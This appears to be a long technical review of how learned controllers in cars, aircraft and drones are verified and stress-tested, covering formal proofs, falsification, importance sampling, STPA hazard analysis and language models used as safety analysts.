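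### When the property is wrong or incomplete

All four tools in the closed-loop competition proved that a learned cruise controller keeps a safe distance when the car ahead slows down. But the benchmark covers five seconds, and the car ahead brakes at only about 0.2 g. Uber's test car in Tempe could brake at 0.92 g. The proofs do not apply if the car ahead brakes harder than in the benchmark or if a third car cuts in.

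A property can also be too strict. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, the aircraft violates the property if it comes within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude during the first ten seconds. At that point the two aircraft still have at least 15 seconds before they lose horizontal separation, so a violation is not yet a near miss.

More seriously, engineers can prove that a system does exactly what they intended even if their intention was unsafe. Uber's engineers designed their software to suppress hard braking for one second, so they could presumably have proved that it always did. A property also cannot exclude a hazard that nobody has thought of.

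### Camera images

Goodloe argues in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that the main obstacle to proof is the need for a specification precise enough to check. Engineers can write one for collision avoidance because they know how to build such systems by conventional means and can say what a correct answer is. Nobody can yet write one for vision systems such as the pedestrian detector discussed earlier.

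Researchers often prove local robustness instead. This means that a network N gives the same answer for every image x that is close enough to a given image x₀:

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀).

The property does not require the answer for x₀ to be right, so a network that classifies a pedestrian as a shadow can still be provably robust for that image. The property also covers only very similar images. One benchmark for indoor robots uses camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 45 miles an hour covers in half a microsecond. The best tools proved 93 of its 100 cases, but a proof for such small movements gives little assurance about how a network would classify images of the same street in rain.

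Another approach is to model the camera. One benchmark uses a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. A second network generates the image the camera would see from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two that represent changes in the surroundings. Joining the two networks makes these numbers the input instead of a whole image, and nine tools settled all 60 of the resulting problems. However, the proofs cover only images that the second network can generate. If its training images included no fuel spills on the taxiway, for example, the proofs do not cover that edge case.

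### Dynamics missing from the model

Long before they used neural networks, control engineers learned how much a small omission from a model can matter. By 1980 they had proofs that certain adaptive controllers would keep a machine stable. In 1985 Charles Rohrs and colleagues published a counterexample showing that such a controller could become unstable, even though the proof was correct, because the model left out a fast part of the machine's response.

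In the simplified model, the machine's output y responds to the control input u as

dy/dt = −y + 2u.

If the controller applies u = −ky, this becomes dy/dt = −(1 + 2k)y. Any deviation dies away for every positive gain k, and a higher gain makes it die away faster. In the model, raising the gain is therefore always safe.

Rohrs and colleagues added a lag that settles within a fraction of a second, which an engineer might reasonably ignore. With the lag included, the machine is stable only while the gain k stays below about 17. Above that, each correction arrives too late and the oscillations grow. The adaptive rule kept adjusting the gain as long as any error remained, and a small persistent disturbance was enough to sustain one. The gain could therefore rise slowly for a long time while the machine seemed to behave well, and then cross the limit. The adaptive controller of the X-15 had also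 oscillated because its gain was too high for the conditions.

Engineers responded with adaptive controllers designed to tolerate such omissions. Some stop adapting when the error is small enough to be noise. Others keep the gain within fixed limits, or continually pull it back towards a safe value. Their proofs allow for disturbances up to a stated size and for omitted dynamics that are sufficiently small or fast. In exchange, they usually guarantee only that the error will stay small, rather than that it will shrink to zero. The proofs still depend on a model, although it no longer has to be exact.

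Proofs about learned controllers depend on similar details. In one benchmark, a network has to bring a pendulum within a certain range of angles in half a second. Three tools proved that it does, assuming the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. A fourth tool, immrax, assumes continuous updates and found a run that fails. Which result applies depends on how the engineers install the network. Another benchmark replaces a drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them, so a proof of stability applies directly only to the approximation.

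### Rounding errors and faulty tools

Many verification tools model calculations with exact numbers, but a computer on board a machine rounds the result of each calculation. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, so then subtracting 100 million gives 0 instead of 1. Changing the order of the operations can change the answer.

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They looked for images that a verifier would only just certify as robust, meaning that no small change to the image could alter the network's answer. They then found small changes that did alter it when the network ran on a real computer. They also constructed a network that caused another kind of verifier to give a wrong result.

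The organisers of the 2026 competition faced the same problem. Earlier rules allowed a counterexample to break the stated limits slightly, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Ladner and colleagues now require a counterexample's input to meet the original limits exactly, and they run every counterexample in one fixed software environment. They acknowledge that a case very close to the boundary could still give a different result on another system.

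The tools also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, returned 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, whereas α,β-CROWN returned one. In the long term, the organisers want to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

Rounding is probably the easiest of these gaps to close. If engineers need a steering command to stay below 1.5 and can prove that it stays below 1.4, an error of a few millionths does not matter. Some tools also include rounding in their bounds. A margin in the output does not help, however, if the property is wrong or the model omits a hazard.

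### What partial proofs can achieve

Few researchers expect to verify a whole vehicle. Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) call that unrealistic in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*. They consider it far harder than proving every desirable behaviour of a microprocessor with billions of transistors. But a narrower proof still rules out a whole class of failures, including those too rare to appear in any test, if it is sound and its assumptions hold. A failed attempt can also be useful, because a counterexample gives engineers an exact input to investigate. A proof about a simple fallback controller can help protect a machine whose main controller is too large to verify.

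Engineers can also train controllers to be easier to verify. In one benchmark, a robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Its designers trained one controller on single states, as is usual, and another on sets of possible states. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in just over 2 seconds, while JuliaReach could verify only the second.

For a machine that relies on a camera, a proof can take imperfect perception as its starting point. Suppose a hovering drone corrects half of its estimated deviation from the target height at each step. Its estimate is wrong by at most 10 centimetres, and a gust can move it by at most 5 centimetres per step. If D is the largest possible deviation before a step, the largest possible deviation afterwards is

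D′ = ½D + ½ × 10 + 5.

A drone that starts at the target height can never move more than 20 centimetres away from it, because at D = 20 the formula gives 20 again. This holds for any pattern of errors, including the long runs of similar errors that make average accuracy misleading.

In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to late computations as well as inaccurate estimates. Proofs often assume that the controller never misses a deadline, which is increasingly hard to guarantee on a busy computer. They instead limit how many deadlines the controller may miss in a row and calculate how far the machine can stray from its ideal path. If the drone could miss three corrections in a row, its largest deviation would rise from 20 to 50 centimetres. That would still be safe at a height of two metres, but not in a narrow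 shaft.

This makes the remaining assumptions much easier to state. Engineers only have to specify how wrong the height estimate may be, not what every camera image should look like. During test flights, they can compare the estimate with an accurate instrument's reading many times a second and look for errors that approach the limit, without waiting for a crash. But if a learned component produces the estimate, the evidence that its error never exceeds 10 centimetres is still statistical. A floor pattern that never appeared in the test flights could make the estimate wrong by a metre, and the proof would no longer apply.

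## How are edge cases searched for?

Rare failures, such as an unfamiliar floor pattern upsetting the drone's height estimate, take a very long time to appear in ordinary flights. Engineers can instead look for them using falsification, a directed search for an input or scenario that makes a system violate a stated property. The search usually runs in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody and engineers can replay it exactly.

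### Turning a safety rule into a number

A car either obeys or breaks a rule such as "keep at least 2 metres from the vehicle ahead". A yes-or-no result gives a search little to work with, because almost every run comes back "yes". Engineers therefore turn the rule into a number, called robustness, which is positive when the system obeys the rule and negative when it violates it. Here the robustness is

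ρ = (smallest gap during the run) − 2.

A run with ρ = 20 passed by a wide margin, while one with ρ = 0.5 nearly failed. An optimiser can search for scenarios with ever lower ρ without any information about how the controller works.

Suppose a slower vehicle cuts in ahead of a simulated car. The optimiser sets the gap at that moment and the difference in speed. The car reacts after half a second and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, but the optimiser receives only the resulting ρ.

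| Run | Gap at cut-in (m) | Speed difference (m/s) | Smallest gap (m) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 | 25.4 | 23.4 |
| 2 | 25 | 5 | 20.4 | 18.4 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 16.7 | 14.7 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 1.7 | −0.3 |

The second run shortens the gap and the third doubles the speed difference. Both changes lower ρ, so the fourth run combines them and shortens the gap further. The fifth run goes further in the same direction and breaks the rule. Real searches vary many more quantities, and some optimisers occasionally accept a worse result to avoid getting stuck.

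This search succeeds because the danger grows gradually, but a learned controller can also fail abruptly. If the car's camera misses only white trailers against a bright sky, a run with a slightly greyer trailer may still show a comfortable gap. The value of ρ would then give no indication that a failure is close by, and the optimiser could find the right combination only by luck.

### Testing a taxiing aircraft

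Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used the VerifAI toolkit to test TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway (*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, 2020). A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a camera on the wing, and a hand-written controller turns those estimates into steering. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The university researchers did not know which images Boeing had trained the network on, so they could not aim their tests at gaps in the training data.

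Each test lasted 30 seconds in a flight simulator. The researchers varied six conditions: the aircraft's distance along the runway, its distance from the centreline, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline, so it only had to stay within 1.5 metres of it after the first ten seconds.

Random sampling was enough to find failures. The aircraft met the requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%. Finding out why was harder, so the team plotted ρ against each condition.

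Two causes were easy to see. The system did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where a second runway crosses and hides the markings. Performance was also erratic on clear, bright afternoons, which was harder to explain. The team noticed in the images that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared. A sunny afternoon is not an extreme condition, so tests at the corners of the operating range could easily have missed this problem.

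The team also gave the steering controller the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate. The failures they had found no longer occurred, so errors in the network's estimates had caused them.

They then retrained the network in several ways, always with a training set of the original size.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
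| Boeing's original images | 55% | 9.1% |
| New random images from all conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New images spread evenly over all conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New images, with extra weight on the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last network handled the crossing better but did worse on the rest of the runway. Adding failures to an existing training set worked even less well. When the team further trained the network that had scored 82%, using 20% more images, random extra images raised the score to 85%, but extra images of the crossing lowered it to 73%. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, although TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing never intended to deploy.

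An adaptive search could have found the crossing without anyone studying charts. The cross-entropy method runs a batch of scenarios, picks those with the lowest ρ, shifts its sampling towards them and repeats. After about 1,200 runs on a retrained network, it was drawing 95% of its starting positions from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 metres.

### The most likely path to failure

The scenario with the lowest ρ may be of little use to engineers, because an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no controller could avoid that crash. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely way for a system to fail.

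Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat everything outside the system's control as a series of disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the actions of other pilots. A search program chooses a disturbance at each step and learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. Its total reward is

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T + (a bonus for a failure, or a penalty for how widely it missed one),

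where p₁ is the probability of the first disturbance, and so on. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among paths that end in failure, the likeliest earns the most. A crash that needs one gust with a probability of one in 1,000 beats a crash that needs three independent gusts of one in 20 each, because their joint probability is one in 8,000.

The team used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X was to replace an older system, TCAS, and belongs to the same family as ACAS Xu, the subject of the proofs discussed earlier. Flight tests can contribute little here because, as *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains, scripted flights during development cover only a few encounters, and the aircraft must stay safely apart throughout.

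Lee and colleagues searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions typical of US air traffic. The search chose how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. In 18 encounters, it produced a near mid-air collision, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one of these, the system told a pilot to climb, but the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. Plain random simulation found no near mid-air collisions in the same computing time.

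With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. If an aircraft receives conflicting messages from two others, it stays level and lets them go around it. In some encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so none of them moved out of the way. The rule was sensible for each pair but failed when the pairs were combined. The developers already knew about this problem, but the search found it without any hint of where to look.

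The method can also compare two systems. Across 2,700 starting situations, the search found 10 in which ACAS X could have a near collision that TCAS would have avoided, and 22 in which the reverse was true. ACAS X tends to alert later, which spares pilots many unnecessary warnings but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

Some of these failures are less likely in reality than in the simulator. For example, the simulated pilots received no early warning of nearby traffic, and real pilots who get one are less likely to manoeuvre suddenly towards another aircraft. In other respects the simulated conditions were easier than real ones, since the sensors had no noise and the pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay.

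### Estimating how often failures happen

The search steered the pilots towards near collisions, so finding them in 18 of 100 searches does not mean that 18% of encounters end in one. Importance sampling can recover the true rate from steered runs.

Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in each run. If plain simulation is used to estimate that probability, the relative error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures seen. Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes 100 failures, or about 100 million runs.

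Now suppose that a sampler changes the odds so that 1% of runs fail. To correct for this, each failure x counts with a weight of

w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

where p(x) is the scenario's probability in normal operation and q(x) is its probability under the sampler. If the sampler makes every failure 10,000 times as likely, each one counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. In 10,000 runs there will be about 100 failures, so the estimate is

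(100 × 1/10,000) / 10,000 = 1/1,000,000.

This is the correct rate, and the relative error is still about 10% because the number of failures is the same. The sampler has reduced the work by a factor of 10,000.

The weights have to be nearly equal for this to work. Suppose the system has a second kind of failure, with a probability of four in a million, that the engineers don't know about. Their sampler produces it only once in 10 million runs, so there is a 99.9% chance that it never appears in a test of 10,000 runs. If it doesn't appear, the engineers will report a failure rate of one in a million, give or take 10%, when the true rate is five in a million.

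If the second kind did appear once, its weight of 40 would push the estimate to about 800 times the true value. The estimates would be correct on average over an enormous number of tests, but almost every individual test would give an estimate that was much too low. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that such a test can also look reliable, because the engineers calculate the margin of error from the same runs that missed the second region.

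They propose estimating an upper limit on the failure rate instead. A neural network learns a region meant to contain every failure, and the sampler then measures the probability of that whole region. The guarantee holds if making a dangerous condition more extreme never makes the system safe again. That assumption may be reasonable for the distance to a car that cuts in. But TaxiNet performed badly in the early morning, well at noon and erratically in the afternoon, so I don't expect many learned controllers to satisfy the condition for every input.

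Adaptive sampling is also circular. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out that a sampler needs many examples of failures to learn where failures occur. Newer samplers still have trouble when failures are scattered across separate regions. In a test problem from *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) with only two inputs and three failure regions, adaptive samplers easily overlook the third region as failures become rarer.

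### Accelerated driving tests

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole drives through traffic. The other cars in their tests nearly always behave normally, but at selected moments a neural network sets the probability that the car best placed to cause a crash will make a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. To get round the curse of rarity, the team trained this network only on dangerous moments, which in one experiment meant discarding 99.3% of time steps.

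The first tests were simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane motorway. The car under test crashed about once in 6 million drives in ordinary traffic and about once in 310 in the hostile traffic. After weighting, the two methods agreed on the overall crash rate and on the types and severity of crashes. Reaching a set precision took 190 million drives in ordinary traffic and about 91,000 in hostile traffic, or about 2,100 times fewer.

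The agreement is good evidence because the team simulated 234 million ordinary drives for the comparison. But those drives contained only about 37 crashes, so a type of crash that makes up a few per cent of the total could have been missing from both sets of results.

The team then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on the motorway track and 117 on the urban one, whereas ordinary traffic would have needed more than 20 million on each. Running that many tests with a real car is not feasible, so these estimates cannot be checked as directly.

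One alternative way of training the hostile traffic steadily raised the crash rate, which looked like progress, but the resulting test underestimated how often the car would crash. The team avoided this by keeping the method of collecting training data fixed. They knew the estimate was too low because they could compare it with millions of ordinary drives, a comparison most developers would not have the resources to make.

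The tests also varied only the roads and the movements of other vehicles. Feng and colleagues list four further groups of conditions, including weather, temporary changes to the road, and road signs and rules. Their crash rates therefore do not cover driving in conditions such as icy bridges and roadworks.

More recent work has moved from open-source driving software to commercial products, which fail less often. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planner of a commercial driverless truck. In their scenario, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Plain random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs.

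Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, but it kept repeating one pattern of errors. A second method, which trained a generative model on increasingly dangerous error patterns, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and far more likely under the assumed sensor errors. Adaptive stress testing is designed to find likely failures, so it is odd that the collisions it found were less likely. Its settings probably explain part of this, since a heavy penalty for every run without a collision favours any collision, however improbable.

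In four of the nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to recover, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. They took the sensor errors from an assumed specification of how inaccurate a sensor may be, not from measurements on a real truck. The collisions therefore show weaknesses in a truck whose sensors only just meet that specification, but not how often it would crash.

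In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing in industry, practitioners say they already use similar rare-event techniques but struggle when a scenario has too many quantities to vary.

### Scenarios from generative models

The searches described so far adjust quantities that an engineer has listed in advance. Generative models could produce scenes that nobody set up by hand. However, *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) points out that recorded traffic contains few dangerous events, which often limits generators that learn from it.

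Waymo (2026) tries to avoid the shortage of recorded edge cases by building on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind trained on a huge and varied collection of videos. The resulting world model, announced in February, generates what a car's cameras and laser scanners would record as the car drives through an invented scene. Genie 3's broader training allows the new model to show things that Waymo's fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant on the road, or a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Engineers can change a scene with a written instruction, rearrange the road and its users, or replay a real drive in which the car acts differently. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation.

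Waymo's announcement shows examples of these scenes, but it gives no figures for how closely they match real sensor data, how many are new, or how many failures they have exposed. The strangest scenes are the hardest to check for realism because there may be no real data to compare them with, such as a laser scan of an elephant in traffic. If the model drew flood water as a solid surface, a car could pass a simulated test but fail on a real flooded street.

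The scenes may be new to the fleet, but engineers have to think of an object, such as an elephant, before they can type it in. The car's response may still surprise them, and such tests are meant to find these unknown hazards in scenes the engineers had already imagined.

A language model can also propose the scenarios. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, published in October 2026, one language model designs obstacle courses for a simulated robot and a second model critiques them. The robot, trained by trial and error, has to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting anything. It attempts each course 50 times. If it succeeds 45 times or fewer, collides more than 24 times or misses too many tiles, the program prompts for similar courses. Otherwise it prompts for different ones.

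The researchers compared 512 of these courses with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot completed about 80% of its attempts on the random courses and a smaller share on the generated ones, where it also collided more. Dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point caused some of the worst results.

However, the language model usually chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random courses had a minimum of one or five obstacles and a maximum of 10, with one to 20 tiles. Some of the extra failures may therefore come from more crowded courses. A fairer baseline would have placed 10 obstacles and 20 tiles at random. Some generated courses also broke the rules by using more than 10 obstacles.

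The generated courses were also less varied in layout. Obstacles tended to lie along eight compass directions, in patterns such as circles and lines, and two of the three worst courses were versions of the same design. The researchers accept that the method covers less of the space than random generation and recommend using both. The evidence supports that advice but does not yet show that the language model finds kinds of failure that a well-designed random test would miss.

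Collision counts can be misleading for generated traffic too. *RiskFlow* (2026) warns that a high collision rate may come from vehicles that accelerate implausibly hard or leave the road. Scenes that look right to a person may have the same problem. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore proposes checking whether a real vehicle could follow the generated paths, and whether engineers can reliably steer the generator towards the variations they want. These checks could show that a scenario is possible, but engineers would still need to know how often it occurs to estimate its risk.

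### When a search finds nothing

Adaptive stress testing found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible in those encounters or the search had missed one.

Random testing that finds no failures still gives an upper limit on the failure rate. By the 3/p rule, the truck's 2,000 runs without a collision give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.15% of such runs would end in one, given the assumed sensor errors. An unsuccessful guided search gives no such limit, because its runs do not follow the probabilities of normal operation. In *Safety Assurance for Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Sidrane (2021) asked how engineers could know when they had done enough adaptive stress testing. One idea was to use the search program's confidence as a sign of which regions it had explored well. The October 2026 framework for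 generating obstacle courses still has no absolute measure of coverage.

A search also cannot find edge cases outside the space that its designers chose. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) observes that users generally decide which quantities to vary without drawing directly on crash records. The simulator can also limit the search. The simulator used for TaxiNet seemed to show rain only when its rain setting reached about 25%, so Fremont and colleagues set that as the minimum for wet weather. They therefore did not test the system in light rain, although nobody had concluded that light rain was safe.

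The property being tested also limits what a search can find. Warner and colleagues' simulation stops when the truck hits another vehicle, which is reasonable if the aim is to prevent collisions. A simulation of Cruise's robotaxi with the same stopping rule would have ended when the car struck the pedestrian, just before it pulled over and dragged the person along the road. To find that failure, testers would have had to let the simulation continue and add a rule that the car must not move with a person underneath it.

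Simulator errors matter most when they hide a failure. Engineers can often expose a false alarm by repeating the scenario on a test track, but they have no reason to repeat a dangerous scenario that looked safe in the simulator. A simulator can hide failures in the same way by leaving out an interaction, such as the extractor fan's effect on the stove.

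## How are unrecognised interactions searched for?

Engineers can put an interaction into a simulator only after someone suspects that it exists. Analysts traditionally look for problems by examining a machine part by part. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part could fail and work out how each failure would affect the whole machine. For a delivery drone, they would find that a fogged lens obscures the camera's view and that a dead battery cell shortens the flight.

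### When nothing breaks

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each part can fail, so it does not cover problems that arise when every part works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Customers took the cars onto ferries and switched off the engines, and the devices disabled the cars when the ferries moved. The ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Every device had worked as designed, so an analyst listing ways for it to fail would have had no reason to consider ferries.

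Leveson and Thomas explain that separate analyses add up to a correct analysis of the whole only if each part behaves the same alone as it does in the system and there are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions. A learned controller works in a closed loop, so it does not meet the second condition.

Other traditional methods cover more than one failure at a time. In fault tree analysis, for example, analysts start from an accident and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it, but those events are usually failures too. According to a presentation published by INCOSE, an international society of systems engineers, FMEA will pick up unreliability in a machine that is still safe, but a different method is needed when a machine is unsafe even though every part is reliable.

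### A drone with nowhere to land

Analysts can search for unrecognised interactions using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which builds on Leveson's view that accidents result from inadequate control. They ask which commands could be dangerous, whether or not anything has failed. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) notes that STPA, unlike failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), does not consider how likely a failure is.

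Imagine a delivery drone with three parts that each meet their requirements:

- A learned landing controller lands the drone on a pad in the customer's garden. If it sees a person on the pad, it aborts the landing and climbs away.
- A battery manager sends the drone to a spare pad when the charge gets low. It must always keep twice the charge needed to fly straight there.
- A no-fly boundary keeps the drone out of the airspace over a hospital whenever a helicopter is due.

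A child runs onto the pad, and the landing controller aborts the landing. The charge is low, so the battery manager orders the drone to the spare pad, which is 900 metres away on the far side of the hospital. At 10 metres a second, the drone would take 90 seconds to fly there in a straight line, and it has enough charge for 180. But a helicopter is due, so the drone has to take the permitted route around the hospital, which is 2.4 kilometres long and takes 240 seconds. The drone runs out of charge and falls a minute before it would have reached the spare pad.

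An analyst using STPA would begin with the losses to prevent, such as an injury or a wrecked drone. The analyst would then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss under the worst conditions. One hazard is that the drone is in the air without enough charge to reach a place where it may land. Inverting this hazard gives the safety constraint that the drone must always have enough charge to reach such a place.

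In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of the commands and information that pass between parts of the system. The battery manager can order a diversion, and the boundary can block a route. The diagram has no arrow from the boundary to the battery manager, which is a clue to an unrecognised interaction.

The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA has four types of unsafe control action. For the landing controller's command to abort and climb, they might look like this.

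| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | It carries on landing although a child is on the pad |
| The controller gives the command | It aborts when the drone lacks the charge to reach another permitted pad |
| It gives the command at the wrong time | It aborts only when the rotors are within the child's reach |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | It stops climbing before the drone is above the trees |

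If a child is on the pad and the battery is low, the first two rows both apply. Landing and aborting are both unsafe, so no rule for the landing controller alone can solve the problem. The analyst has to add a requirement that the drone must not start its descent unless it has enough charge to reach a second pad by a permitted route.

In the last step, the analyst works out causal scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe one might not take effect. Here the battery manager calculates that the spare pad is 90 seconds away, because it measures distance in a straight line and nobody designed it to receive the hospital's airspace closures. Sending it the closures would fix that scenario but raise another, in which the hospital closes its airspace after the descent has begun and the check is already out of date. The designers would need to arrange advance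 notice of closures or an emergency landing place on the near side.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) similarly traces a real accident, the loss of a spacecraft landing on Mars. The unsafe control action was a command to switch off the thrusters while the craft was still in the air. The computer gave this command because its software had recorded the craft as being on the ground, after the sensors registered the vibration of the unfolding legs as a touchdown. According to the handbook, engineers expected these false signals, but the software requirements did not mention them.

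Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete, meaning that a command cannot be unsafe in a fifth way. The analysis can still be incomplete, because the analyst has to supply the circumstances for each type. For example, an analyst who never thinks of the hospital will not write the second row of the table.

### How well does STPA work?

In every comparison Leveson and Thomas know of, STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found and many more, often involving software, and it cost less. But they developed and teach the method, so independent tests carry more weight. One independent test compared STPA with two other whole-system methods. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability when the same analysts repeated their work, and only weak to moderate validity against a reference analysis. Finding more risks therefore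 doesn't necessarily make an analysis better, and a second analysis of the drone might well find different problems.

STPA also needs changes to suit learned components. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to such systems, most often autonomous vehicles, and found two gaps. Only two of the papers modelled the system's development as well as its operation, although the cause of a bad output may lie in the training data. All 31 treated the learned component as a single block.

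The team's extended version adds control loops for preparing data and training the network, and divides the network into its layers. For the drone, the analyst would treat the people who choose training images as a controller too, and ask what happens if they leave out images of children lying flat on the pad. The addition is sensible, but the evidence for it is thinner, because the team's trial on a learned emergency braking system mainly compared how much of the system each diagram covered. A larger diagram gives analysts more commands to examine, but they may not find more real hazards.

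### Language models as analysts

STPA produces a lot of paperwork because a single command can have several unsafe control actions, each with several causes. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes that language models draft the unsafe control actions and causal scenarios for engineers. In an early trial, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's analyses with published expert analyses, including one of emergency braking. ChatGPT was too unreliable to use alone, but experts who worked closely with it could do better than experts by themselves.

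Language models differ widely in how many unsafe control actions they list. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that creates a blank entry for each command and each of the four types of unsafe control action, so that a model cannot skip one. They tested it on emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system, compared with 45 for GPT-4o. Without a human analysis for comparison, it is hard to say whether the longer lists are thorough or padded.

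In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), repeated queries quickly raised the share of correct unsafe control actions that the models found, but that share levelled off at about 92%. Meanwhile, a growing share of the answers were wrong.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a more traditional analysis, using 3,000 cases from the car industry. Every case involved the same malfunction, a car that drives forward when it should not, in different traffic and weather. The models were very good at listing who was at risk. But they had a serious weakness for a search for interactions, because they often left out the scenario details that mattered, and the best score for explaining how the particular situation led to danger was only 0.2 out of 1.

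The models were also poor at rating risk. The best model scored 0.261 on a measure that gives each risk level equal weight and has a perfect score of 1. When asked to write out their reasoning, the models dismissed 41% of the cases that needed special safety measures, compared with 15% when they were not asked.

The human reviewers in that project agreed on about 90% of the entries before a senior engineer settled the rest. This is not directly comparable with the much weaker reliability results for STPA, because the reviewers had been trained on the same examples and were checking existing analyses, which is easier to agree on than analyses produced independently.

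In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that engineers who start from a model's list of hazards may spend their time checking its entries instead of looking for missing ones, and may doubt a hazard that is missing from it. The argument is theoretical rather than experimental, but it takes little effort for engineers to write their own list before they see the model's. They would still need to correct the model's list, since Siddique cites a trial in which about half of the unsafe control actions from ChatGPT-4 needed expert correction.

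Trials like SAFARI score a model by how closely it matches what experts have already written. They can show whether a model would save an expert time, but not whether it would find an interaction the experts had missed, because the reference answers would not include it.

### Testing every pair

Engineers can also look for interactions without predicting which factors will interact. Suppose 20 factors affect a drone's flight, such as wind, payload and battery charge, and each can take five values. There are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, full combinations, which is far too many to test. But there are only 190 pairs of factors, each with 25 combinations of values, which makes 4,750 pairs of values. Taking three factors at a time gives 142,500 triples.

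Combinatorial testing covers all the pairs of values with a small set of tests. Each test covers 190 of them at once, one for each pair of the 20 factors. At least 25 tests are necessary, and a simple method that places the factors in a grid with four rows and five columns needs 50.

In the first 25 tests, all the factors in a row share a value. Number the values 0 to 4, and let a and b run through all 25 combinations of those numbers. The four rows take the values

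a, b, a + b and a + 2b,

starting again from 0 after 4. Any two of these values determine a and b, so any two rows go through all 25 combinations of values. The next 25 tests do the same for the columns, with a + 3b for the fifth. Any two factors differ in their row or their column, so one batch or the other covers every combination of their values.

Fifty random tests would cover about 87% of the pairs. The planned set covers every pair but not every triple, because fifty tests can cover at most 57,000 of the 142,500 triples, or 40%. The drone's crash depended on three conditions together, a child on the pad, a low battery and a closed hospital airspace, so a set that covers every pair might still miss it. Covering every triple takes at least 125 tests, and usually a few hundred.

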